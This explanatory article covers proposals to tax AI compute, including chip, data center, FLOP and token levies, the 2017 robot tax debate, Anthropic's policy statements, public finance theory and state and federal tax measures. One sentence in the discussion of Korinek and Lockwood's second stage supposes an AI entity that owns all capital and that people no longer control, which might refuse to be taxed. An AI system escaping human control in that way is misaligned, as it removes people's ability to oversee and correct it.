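# Taxing AI compute: levies on chips, data centers, computation and tokens

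## What a compute tax would tax, and where the idea came from

A compute tax is a tax on the computing resources that companies own or use to build and run artificial intelligence. Compute means the computing power of specialised chips, which are installed in large numbers in data centers and do arithmetic. Some proposals would tax the chips, others the data centers and their electricity, and others the arithmetic. A token tax falls on the text and other data that the finished system handles for its users. The compute tax and the token tax both grew out of the robot tax, a tax on machines that replace workers, which politicians and the press argued over in 2017.

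### From chip to customer

Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is one step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Models read and write in tokens, small pieces of data that are often a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A larger model performs more operations for each token, so the same number of tokens can require very different amounts of compute.

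A small shop might subscribe to an AI bookkeeping assistant. A company such as Nvidia designs the chips it runs on and sells them to a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that own and run the largest data centers. The hyperscaler installs the chips, buys the electricity and rents the machines to an AI developer. The developer trains a model and sells access to it, by the token, to the software company that makes the assistant. The shop pays that company a monthly fee rather than paying by the token.

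A government can collect a tax at any of these handovers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten possible taxes on data centers, two on chips, and ten on AI companies and their products. The table follows that grouping but leaves out taxes on data and general tax reform. It also adds a row for computation counted in FLOPs, which the survey does not give its own heading.

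| Where the tax falls | What the government taxes | Who pays the government |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Purchase, import or export of the hardware | Data center operators; importers and exporters |
| Data centers | Property, equipment, electricity, water, emissions, or rented cloud computing | Operators, owners and investors; cloud providers |
| Computation | Operations performed, in FLOPs | The AI developer, or the cloud provider that meters the work |
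| Tokens or revenue | Tokens processed, or income from selling AI | AI companies and their business customers |
| Replaced labour | Robots, layoffs, displaced workers | Employers |

A tax on chips, data centers or FLOPs covers both training and inference, while a token tax covers only inference. Under a token tax, a developer that spends a year training a model owes nothing until customers start using it. Every tax in the table differs from the corporate income tax, which falls on profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. They would still owe a tax on hardware or sales.

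The company that pays a compute tax to the government may not be the one that bears its cost. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to study token taxes, give the example of a 10% tax on tokens that sell for $1, so the developer owes ten cents. If the developer raises the price by ten cents and customers keep buying, the customers bear the tax. If competition from a rival's cheap model keeps the price at $1, the developer bears it. The developer might also press the hyperscaler for lower rent, which would shift some of the cost to the hyperscaler. Economists generally expect the side with fewer alternatives to bear more of a tax, but the split can't be determined from the text of a law, and Irwin and colleagues treat it as an open problem for economic modelling.

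### Taxing the unit or taxing the price

A per-unit tax charges a fixed amount for each chip, FLOP or token, while a tax on value takes a percentage of the price. The two can start out equal but differ once prices change. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and the tax is 50 cents per million, or 5%. If the price falls to $1, the fixed charge is still 50 cents, which is now half the price, while a 5% tax would be five cents. A fixed charge per token also takes a larger share of the price of cheaper models, which tend to use less compute.

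Several so-called token taxes are really taxes on value, including the 10% levy in the example above. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, floated another in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). It would take perhaps 3% of the revenue each time someone uses a model and the company makes money. Collecting that tax would require sales records but no count of tokens. A bill that Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed in August 2026 would tax tokens or revenue, whichever comes out higher, according to the interview extract in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*.

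Advocates want a compute tax to raise revenue and to change behaviour, and they do not always say which matters more. Governments depend heavily on taxing wages. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, against $404 billion in corporate taxes. If AI reduces total wages, governments will have to raise the money elsewhere. The tax is also meant to make it more expensive to replace a worker, burden a data center's neighbours, or train ever larger models.

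These purposes call for different designs. A tax meant to raise revenue works best when people change their behavior little, while a tax meant to discourage something raises less money the more it succeeds. For example, Irwin and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, would tax only final consumption and exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another, so as not to discourage investment. But an employer who replaces clerks with software buys that software as a business, and so would pay no extra tax. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the same paper's account of robot taxes, which are supposed to remove the tax advantage of machines over people.

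### The robot tax in 2017

The European episode began in May 2016, when Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report on civil law and robots, most of it about liability and ethics. One paragraph of the draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), suggested considering whether companies should have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for the purpose of taxation and social security contributions. Such a reporting requirement would have been much milder than a tax. The same paragraph urged member states to seriously consider a general basic income.

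By January 2017 the committee version had gone further. The preamble to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) contained a clause on "levying tax on the work performed by a robot", or charging a fee for using and maintaining one. The committee wanted this examined as a way to pay for support and retraining for people who had lost their jobs.

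On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament passed the resolution but rejected the text on a robot tax. The committee had asked only that someone examine such a tax, and the European Commission was free to decline the resolution, though Insurance Journal (2017) described the rejected text as a proposal to impose the tax on robot owners. The resolution as a whole passed by a wide margin, but published counts differ. New Atlas gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Delvaux complained that the opponents had "rejected an open-minded and forward-looking debate". The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, welcomed the rejection and said that such a tax would have hurt innovation and competitiveness.

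Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the idea famous that same month in an interview with the news site Quartz. In the transcript, *Bill Gates* (Delaney, 2017), he gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays income tax and social security tax on that income. If a robot takes over the job, Gates said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." The money could pay for work that machines do badly, such as caring for the elderly and teaching smaller classes. Gates was also content for the tax to slow automation somewhat, so that governments could learn which transition programmes worked.

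In August 2017 the South Korean government announced that it would cut a tax credit for companies that invested in automation. The press called this the world's first robot tax, although it created no new tax and only gave companies that bought robots a smaller reduction in their corporate tax. A smaller credit makes a robot more expensive after tax, as a robot tax would, and Irwin and colleagues count the withdrawal of deductions for automation among the existing robot tax proposals.

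### Why tokens looked easier to count

A robot earns no wage, so a tax "at a similar level" requires an estimate of what a person would have earned for the same work. The tax office must first decide what counts as a robot. Gates had trouble with this in the 2017 interview, asking "what do you call that?" when self-service ordering in restaurants came up.

In its January report, the European Parliament committee called for a common definition of a "smart autonomous robot" and offered some traits. Such a machine gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, has at least a minor physical support and is not alive. Learning from experience was optional. The committee did not write these traits for a tax, and they would make a poor base for one. A welding arm that repeats a single movement would not qualify because it does not adapt, though it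 may have replaced a welder. A program that answers customers' letters probably would not qualify either, because it has no body of its own. A robotic lawnmower might well qualify. Heney (2017), in *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*, reported that EUnited Robotics, a trade association, wanted people to stop applying "robot" to a wide range of AI.

Taxing layoffs instead of machines doesn't help much either, because the tax office must then show that automation caused them. Irwin and colleagues rate an automation levy low on auditability and FLOP and token taxes high. These ratings are their own judgement, but the reasoning behind them is sound, if limited. In an article arguing for an AI tax, Casar likewise points out that AI companies already track usage to work out what to charge their largest customers. Hyperscalers also already record how much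 compute a client uses and whether the client is training a model or running one.

Counting tokens is easier than defining a robot, but a token is not a fixed unit like a litre of petrol. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can produce different counts, and the count also varies with the language. Irwin and colleagues accept this and propose separate rates for different families of models. They also concede that a provider can misreport its count, since customers see the answer but not the process that produced it. The original robot tax was meant to fall on machines that took people's jobs. A plain token tax loses that focus because a token count doesn't show whether the tokens replaced a clerk's work or helped a child with homework, and both are taxed alike.

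In an August 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Gates suggested taxing both AI tokens and robots, observing that an employer pays payroll tax on a new worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot at once as a business expense. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the aims are to make replacing people more expensive and to raise money for those who lose work. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates spoke of a change to the tax system "greater than any in my lifetime". A month later, Gates returned to a position close to that of 2017. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) reports an interview in which Gates proposed defining a "unit of labour" and treating it the same whether a person or a machine supplies it. That would put the tax back on replaced work and bring back the problem of definition.

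### Anthropic's position, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic sells tokens, and when Amodei suggested the 3% levy to Axios in May 2025, he added that it was obviously "not in my economic interest". That year the company set up an Economic Futures Program to fund research and hold symposia on AI's economic effects, and in the autumn it committed $10 million to expanding the program.

That work led to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), published in October, which sorts nine categories of policy ideas by how badly AI disrupts employment. Taxes on compute or token generation are the sixth category and belong to the middle group, for scenarios in which wages fall measurably and large parts of the workforce lose jobs. The company credits the idea to Korinek, a member of its Economic Advisory Council, and Lockwood. They see token taxes as suited to an economy in which people are still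 the main consumers, and compute taxes as suited to a later one in which AI systems consume much of the output. Anthropic wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would directly affect its revenue and profitability. It also said that the nine categories did not necessarily represent its policy positions.

Eight months later, in June, Anthropic (2026) released its own recommendations, the Economic Policy Framework. The framework has three tiers of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. Compute and tokens still appear, but only in the third tier, in a parenthesis that lists them with revenue as ways to measure "sector-specific levies on AI use". The levies are listed as a possible revenue source alongside a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes and "digital dividends" funded by taxing the digital sector. The company says it is "not yet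 ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario.

The tiers do not map exactly onto the groups of 2025, but Anthropic now reserves for the most extreme case taxes that it had listed for moderate disruption. For the second tier, it relies on longer unemployment insurance and says it would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace of displacement, without naming a tax among them. In 2025 the company mentioned taxes on automation as a way to offset the harm that rapid automation does to displaced workers. In 2026 the levies on AI use have the narrower purpose of raising money.

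The accompanying texts are even vaguer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page that introduces the framework, refers only to "new sources of tax revenue". In an essay of the same name and month, Amodei writes that a universal basic income could draw on "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and mentions neither tokens nor compute. The company did put $200 million into an Economic Futures Research Fund, which grew out of the earlier programme. But the title of the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, is stronger than the framework's wording. The company said that it was willing to pay its fair share and named some taxes that might become necessary if unemployment, then 4.3%, reached a level the United States has never sustained.

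## Replacing tax revenue lost when wages shrink

The United States gets about three-quarters of its federal tax revenue from labour, mainly through payroll taxes and the income tax on wages, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If AI does more of the work that people are now paid to do, a government that keeps the same taxes will collect a smaller share of the economy's income, possibly just when more people need its help. A longer working paper by the same two economists, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), sets out the theory, and several opponents of a compute tax also quote it to support their position. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations.

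### The most a tax on wages can raise

Korinek and Lockwood derive a ceiling on what a labour tax can raise, as a share of everything the economy produces:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, and 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. ε measures how strongly people's work responds to take-home pay. With ε = 0.5, the value used in the table, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%. The denominator accounts for people working less as the tax rises. If ε were zero, the government could in principle take all of labour's share.

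| Capital's share of income (α) | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Most the tax can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 60% | 83% | 33% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |

Total American taxes are now about 25% of output. If capital's share of income is 40%, a tax on wages could raise far more than that. At a capital share of 80%, even a 91% tax on wages could not fund government at its present level.

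These are shares of output, though, not dollars. Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI capable of cutting labour's share this far would probably also raise output dramatically, so total wages, and the tax on them, could still grow. On the table's figures, the maximum in dollars would stay the same if output grew about two and a half times while capital's share rose from 40% to 80%.

Some of the argument over whether AI will erode the tax base comes from confusing revenue in dollars with revenue as a share of the economy. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calculates in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that labour's share, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Labour's share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. But ITIF's calculation only tests whether revenue falls in dollars from one year to the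 next. A slower fall in labour's share lasting twenty years would leave revenue growing more slowly than the economy, while much of public spending has historically grown as fast as the economy.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives the best idea of the size of the problem. In its harshest scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office forecasts, many people permanently lose their jobs, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. After thirty years, federal debt is still lower than forecast by 49% of GDP. If the same people received the extra income partly as wages, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP, because the authors assume a 15% tax rate on the capital income and an average of 25.9% on this group's income as a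 whole. The shift to capital therefore costs the government about half of what it would have gained from AI. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the shift would cost a similar share of the revenue gain by 2030, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*.

Forecasts that AI will reduce government debt may depend partly on assumptions about spending. In the mildest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI cuts the debt by 39% of GDP. Only 2 points of that come from higher revenue, while 30 come from assuming that spending on pensions, defence and other programmes will grow more slowly than the economy, which Congress has usually not allowed.

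### Taxing consumption first, AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still do most of the consuming, and they argue that the government should move towards taxing consumption. A consumption tax applies to money from any source. With a 25% tax on purchases, $100 buys $80 worth of goods, whether the $100 came from wages or from selling shares, so the effect is the same as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. If the rate stays constant, the tax gives people no reason to spend now instead of saving. A yearly tax on investment income does penalise saving, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly exempt the normal return, which is the profit needed to make an investment worthwhile. Raising all current American tax revenue from consumption alone would take a rate of about 37.5%.

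A token tax fits this stage if it falls only on private chatbot use, and the authors would collect it through a sales tax or value-added tax (VAT). They treat compute as capital and would not tax it for now, except as a fallback. Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), observes that a token tax with a business exemption is a sales tax or VAT on consumer AI services. That seems right, so the best-known academic support for token taxes is for a fairly ordinary tax.

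In the second stage, AI systems use most of the economy's resources, for instance to build more data centers and power plants. A consumption tax can't reach output that no person consumes. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of this stage, an AI entity owns all the capital, and the government takes a share of it each year for people to live on. Taking a larger share gives people living now more to live on but slows the capital's growth, which leaves less for later generations.

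In the simplest version, the best yearly rate is one minus the human discount factor, the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. With a standard discount factor of 0.96, the rate is 4%. In another version, people care more about keeping consumption even over time and AI capital grows by 20% a year. The rate then rises to about 11%, because later generations will be much richer and that is a reason to take more now.

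Both rates apply to the whole stock of capital, so they are heavier than income taxes at the same rates. If $100 of AI capital grows to $120 in a year, a 4% tax takes $4.80, or nearly a quarter of the growth, and the 11% tax takes about $13, or nearly two-thirds. A compute tax would be one way to collect the money, since computing hardware would be such an entity's main productive asset.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a response to an earlier draft, Weinzierl (2025) doubts that the second stage needs a new kind of tax. If people are still in charge of the AI, they can use the capital taxes that most countries already have, and with so much abundance, the investment lost to those taxes would hardly matter. If people are not in charge, it is unclear why the AI would let anyone tax it. The model leaves this question out by assuming that the government sets a rate and the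 AI entity pays.

### The objection to taxing an input

Most compute today is an intermediate input, which businesses buy to produce something else. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with good enough taxes on final purchases and incomes should not tax such inputs. Economists call this result production efficiency.

Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of compute or by another method for $105. Without a tax, it chooses compute. A 10% tax raises the compute cost to $110, so the company switches to the $105 method. The job now uses $5 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would have raised money without changing how the company did the job.

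A tax on inputs can also compound along the supply chain. If a 10% token tax applies at every sale, a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company for $110, and the software company resells them to a shop for $121. A software company that ran its own model would avoid one of the two charges, so it has a reason to merge or build in-house even when buying would be cheaper before tax.

Korinek and Lockwood themselves write that a compute tax now "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht repeats the line, and so does Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*. The critics add several practical points:

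- Economic Forces argues that the base is too narrow to pay for anything like a basic income without very high rates, and quotes Korinek telling the Wall Street Journal that the tax "would raise a little bit of money". If data centers can move abroad, Albrecht adds, workers may end up bearing the tax through lower wages.
- ITIF expects developers to build in Brazil, Mexico or the United Arab Emirates instead, and smaller firms to put off adopting AI.
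- Reason Foundation thinks it is too early to rewrite the tax code for a shift in the economy that may never come, and prefers changes to consumption or profit taxes if it does.
- At the Tax Foundation, a think tank, Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, compares the idea to taxing inventory software in the 1980s and would rather have a VAT.

The damage an input tax does depends heavily on its rate. With a 3% tax in the example above, compute costs $103, the company keeps using it and the government collects $3. Economists usually assume that the waste grows with the square of the rate, so a low compute tax would do little harm. It would also raise little money because, as Albrecht points out, the tax base is narrow.

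### Wages, machines and exceptional profits

The production efficiency theorem assumes that the rest of the tax system is in good order. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, accept the theorem but argue that American taxes don't meet this condition. They put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms, with more generous depreciation rules accounting for about half of the decline. The gap has not closed since, and Dynan and colleagues cite Congressional Budget Office estimates of around 6% on new equipment over the coming decade, though the rate on structures is about 21%.

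Suppose the $105 method in the earlier example is to hire a clerk who would otherwise be out of work. At a tax rate of 25.5%, the government gets about $27 of the $105 and the clerk keeps about $78. The $27 is a transfer that uses up no resources, so the clerk's work costs society closer to $78, which is less than the $100 of compute. Here the compute tax pushes the company towards the method that costs society less. If the clerk would have found another job, this advantage disappears, because the government would have collected the $27 anyway.

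Workers pay income and payroll taxes on their wages, and employers pay payroll tax on top, but neither tax applies to machines. Acemoglu and colleagues count these taxes when they compare how labour and machines are taxed. Muresianu denies that the tax code favours automation, because a company can deduct all its wages from its taxable profit but must often spread the deduction for a machine over several years. That is true of the tax on a company's profit, but the comparison by Acemoglu and colleagues is more relevant to a company choosing between workers and machines.

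Ideally, they would cut the tax on labour to about 18% and raise the tax on capital to about 27%, which increases employment by 4% in their model. If that is impossible, they would add a tax of about 10% on automation alone, meaning the use of machines for tasks in which people have the advantage. Employment would then rise by about 1.1%. They find that the best second-choice policy combines this automation tax with a slightly lower tax on capital in general. A compute tax, by contrast, would not single out automation. It would fall on weather forecasting and protein research as well as on software that replaces a clerk.

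Another reply is that consumption taxes have limits of their own. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, the ideal consumption tax has no upper bound. In practice people evade high taxes, or do things for themselves that they would otherwise pay for, and the United States would first have to create a national VAT. When such limits hold the consumption tax down, the model calls for some tax on the normal return to capital after all. This is the one case in which the authors would accept a compute tax for revenue in the first stage. (A tax meant to steer companies towards technologies that help workers rests on a separate argument.)

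Governments can also tax rent, the profit above the normal return, without discouraging investment. Suppose a company would build a data center for a profit of $8 million a year but expects $30 million. The government could take most of the extra $22 million and the company would still build. Korinek and Lockwood think taxing rent could matter a great deal if a few firms dominate AI, and they count computing hardware makers that earn monopoly profits among those firms. A flat charge per chip or per FLOP would be a poor substitute, because a firm that barely breaks even would pay the same rate as a monopolist.

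It is hard to tell rent from luck. A fund that backs ten risky start-ups and makes a fortune on one may have earned only a fair reward for the risk it took on all ten. In theory, a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct investments at once but not their interest payments, can separate rent from the normal return if the government shares in losses as fully as in gains. Korinek and Lockwood concede that this is hard to do.

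In August 2026, Gordon and Patel argued at the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, that raising revenue conflicts with slowing AI down. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* proposes instead to tax capital income more effectively wherever it comes from. The options include higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains, and an end to the rule that wipes out the tax on gains when an owner dies. The budget figures from Dynan and colleagues support this approach, because in their harshest scenario the government loses so much money due to the low tax on capital income.

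Such a tax also needs no legal definition of AI and doesn't favour one kind of machine over another. But it still discourages saving and investment, an effect Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid in the first stage. Investors can also move their money abroad. Gordon and Patel mention a broad consumption tax as an alternative that many economists prefer.

### Wealth funds and citizen dividends

A government could also own part of the AI industry through a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns can pay for services or cash payments to citizens. Alaska's fund, built on oil revenue, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Korinek and Lockwood like the idea as insurance because the fund would grow if AI took over much of the economy and taxable wages shrank. If AI disappoints, the fund would earn little, but the government could still tax wages. Dynan and colleagues add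 that companies work hard to avoid taxes but want to pay their shareholders, so a government may collect more as a shareholder than it would by taxing a similar share of profits.

One way to fill such a fund is a yearly levy. For illustration, a 3% levy on a base of $700 billion a year would raise $21 billion, or about $60 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the government instead saved the money in a fund and paid out 5% of the fund's value each year, the first payment would be about $3 per person. If investment returns only replaced what the fund paid out, the payment would reach $60 after twenty years of contributions.

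In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require large AI companies to pay a tax in their own stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would pay no cash, but each existing share would represent half as large a stake as before. According to TaxProf Blog, Sanders took up the idea after seeing an article by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In an August essay, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they call a tax the best way to secure the public's standing as a co-owner of AI.

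The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing hardware, advanced robotics or models above a certain size. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the public half would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. The bill allows a yearly payout of 5% of the fund's value, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 a person. That is about 17 times the illustrative levy, because Sanders would take half of the companies' expected future profits at once.

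Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so the $350 billion would have to come mostly from dividends. Most businesses usually considered AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (the payment would be yearly, not monthly as in the headline). Congress would also have to approve each year's spending and decide how much of it went out as cash. The senator's office writes that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses if their value fell, but the public's half would lose value too.

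Reason also argues that the bill would depress the company valuations on which the $7 trillion is based. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint directors, who could put workers' welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit. Supporters want that control for its own sake, but investors would pay less for a company run this way, and the dividend would shrink with the share price.

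In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, a one-time tax on existing capital doesn't reduce investment if it comes as a surprise and nobody expects another. They reject it as a practical policy because investors would fear a repeat. Sanders's version would continue after the first payment, because a company that issued new shares would owe the Treasury an equal number. For companies that grow by selling shares, this would work as an ongoing 50% tax on new investment. If investors put in another $100, the company would be worth $100 more, but private shareholders as a group would own only $50 of the increase.

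## Taxes on chips and data centers

American governments do more to exempt AI hardware from tax than to tax it. Most states waive sales tax on the servers in data centers, and the federal government lets companies deduct the full cost of those servers in the year they buy them. Many of the measures legislators debated in 2026 would reduce these tax breaks.

### State exemptions for servers

A state sales tax adds a percentage to the price of a purchase. A matching use tax applies when a company buys goods in one state and brings them into another. At a rate of 6%, a company that fills a data center with $3 billion of servers would owe $180 million. With an exemption it would owe nothing, though it may have to invest a minimum amount to qualify. Texas requires at least $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Some states exempt only the first purchase, while others also exempt replacements.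 If this company replaces its servers every five years, an exemption that covers replacements would save it another $180 million each time.

Forty states subsidise data centers, most often through the sales tax, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Others offer cheaper utilities, property tax breaks or income tax credits. The costs have grown far beyond what legislators expected. The figures below come from Bloomberg Government and from AutoInformed's summary of a 2026 report by Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies and wants those for data centers ended.

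| State | Earlier cost or estimate | Later cost or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| Texas | $130 million a year, the initial estimate | $1.3 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| Virginia | About $100 million a year, the initial estimate | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Ohio | $555 million in 2024 | $1.6 billion in 2025 |
| Illinois | $10 million at the start of the program | $370 million four years later |

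Virginia's figure rises to nearly $2 billion with local taxes. Fourteen states with exemptions do not publish full annual figures. In states that do, a few companies can receive most of the money. Amazon, for example, got more than 83% of Indiana's exemption in 2025.

These numbers are the tax that states did not collect on equipment companies bought. They overstate the loss if, without the exemptions, some of those companies would have built elsewhere and paid property tax there. A state that drops its exemption alone risks losing data centers to other states, but if forty states dropped theirs together, the data centers they lost would mostly go to other countries.

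The National Taxpayers Union (2026) objects to calling the exemptions subsidies. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment, for the same reason that economists oppose taxing intermediate inputs. That is a fair description of how a sales tax should work, but a minimum investment of $200 million is hard to explain on this principle, since a dentist in Texas who buys one server still pays the tax.

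At least 25 states considered bills to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks in 2026. Such bills passed in eight states and failed in 17, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Connecticut's failed bill would have applied only to future data centers, according to slides by McWard (2026) for the National Conference of State Legislatures. By the center's count, only Maine enacted a repeal of all its data center tax subsidies, although *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's legislature also passed a repeal in late June. Arizona's budget freezes the state's exemption through 2029, according to *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026).

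In April, Washington State ended its tax exemption for replacement servers in data centers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants the legislature to end the remaining exemption, for new data centers. Doing so would raise a little over $25 million a year, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). On these estimates, the exemption for replacement servers was worth more than twice as much to the industry as the one that remains.

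Governors in Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their data center tax incentive programs without legislation, so a later governor can lift the pauses just as easily. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) explains that Ohio's tax credit authority stopped considering new applications after its May meeting while the state studies the industry's effects.

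### Virginia's tax on data center electricity

Virginia has the largest data center market in the world, and in 2026 its legislature could not agree on a budget because of the exemption. The Senate wanted to end it in 2027, eight years early. On June 16 a Senate committee offered to keep it in return for a fee on data centers' backup diesel generators. The fee would have been $35 to $45 per kilowatt, depending on the generators' capacity and emission standards, and raised $582 million in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Six days later the legislature approved a tax on electricity instead and kept the exemption through 2035.

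The Virginia General Assembly's budget law, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2028. It covers data centers with equipment to manage at least one megawatt of power and cooling, but excludes sites that mainly provide internet access or communications. Operators also owe the tax on power they generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by building their own gas plants. The tax on purchased power appears as a separate line on the electricity bill. The first collection was due in September 2026.

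A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and owes about $9.6 million in tax. If it has $3 billion of servers, the exemption saves it $180 million every five years, or $36 million a year, so the tax offsets a little over a quarter of the savings. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* says the exemption costs the state roughly three times the most the tax can raise, and describes the compromise as essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for.

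The Virginia General Assembly expects the tax to raise $600 million a year, which is also the most the state may keep. Data centers would have to use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year to reach that amount. If they use more, the state returns the excess to operators in proportion to what each one paid, so the industry's total tax stops rising. If the state collected $750 million, it would return a fifth of each operator's payment, and the effective rate would fall to 0.88 cents per kilowatt-hour.

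This weakens the tax as a way of making data centers pay for the harm they do. TaxProf Blog calls it a Pigouvian instrument, a tax that charges those who cause harm for its cost to others. A true Pigouvian tax would keep rising with the harm and would distinguish between a kilowatt-hour from a diesel generator and one from a solar panel, which the Senate's rejected fee came closer to doing. Revenue up to the cap goes to the state's general budget rather than specifically to households whose electricity bills have risen.

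Electricity is also only a rough measure of compute. A newer chip performs more operations with the same power, so the tax on each operation falls as hardware improves. An operator that stores family photographs pays the same rate as one that trains a language model. The main advantage of taxing electricity is that meters already measure its use.

Members of Congress have also proposed taxing the energy that data centers use. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wants a federal excise on it, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists such an excise, along with taxes on tokens, among the plans that progressives were floating before the midterm elections. In the House, Rep. Salinas' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would tax data center electricity and put a fifth of the money into the federal fund for cleaning up hazardous waste.

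### Warner's plan to slow down a deduction

Companies pay 21% federal tax on their profit after deducting costs. They ordinarily deduct the cost of a server over several years, but 100% bonus depreciation, also called full expensing, lets them deduct it all at once. For a company that buys $100 million of servers, this cuts tax by $21 million in the first year. An even five-year schedule would cut it by $4.2 million a year, for the same total. The company gains only from having the money sooner, which is worth about $2.6 million at 7% interest. Profitable hyperscalers benefit most, because a company without taxable profit has nothing yet to deduct the cost from.

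In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S. 5054, according to Thomson Reuters). The bill would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers, defined as those that devote at least 20% of their use to developing or running AI. Buildings rated Gold or Platinum under the LEED environmental standard would keep the deduction.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill does not specify how to measure its 20% threshold for AI use. It could be a share of chips, electricity or operating hours, and each would give a different result. A company could also avoid the threshold by spreading its AI work across buildings. If a hyperscaler used 15% of its total capacity for AI and spread that work evenly, every building would stay below 20%. A rival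 that put the same work in a few specialised buildings would lose the deduction for those buildings.

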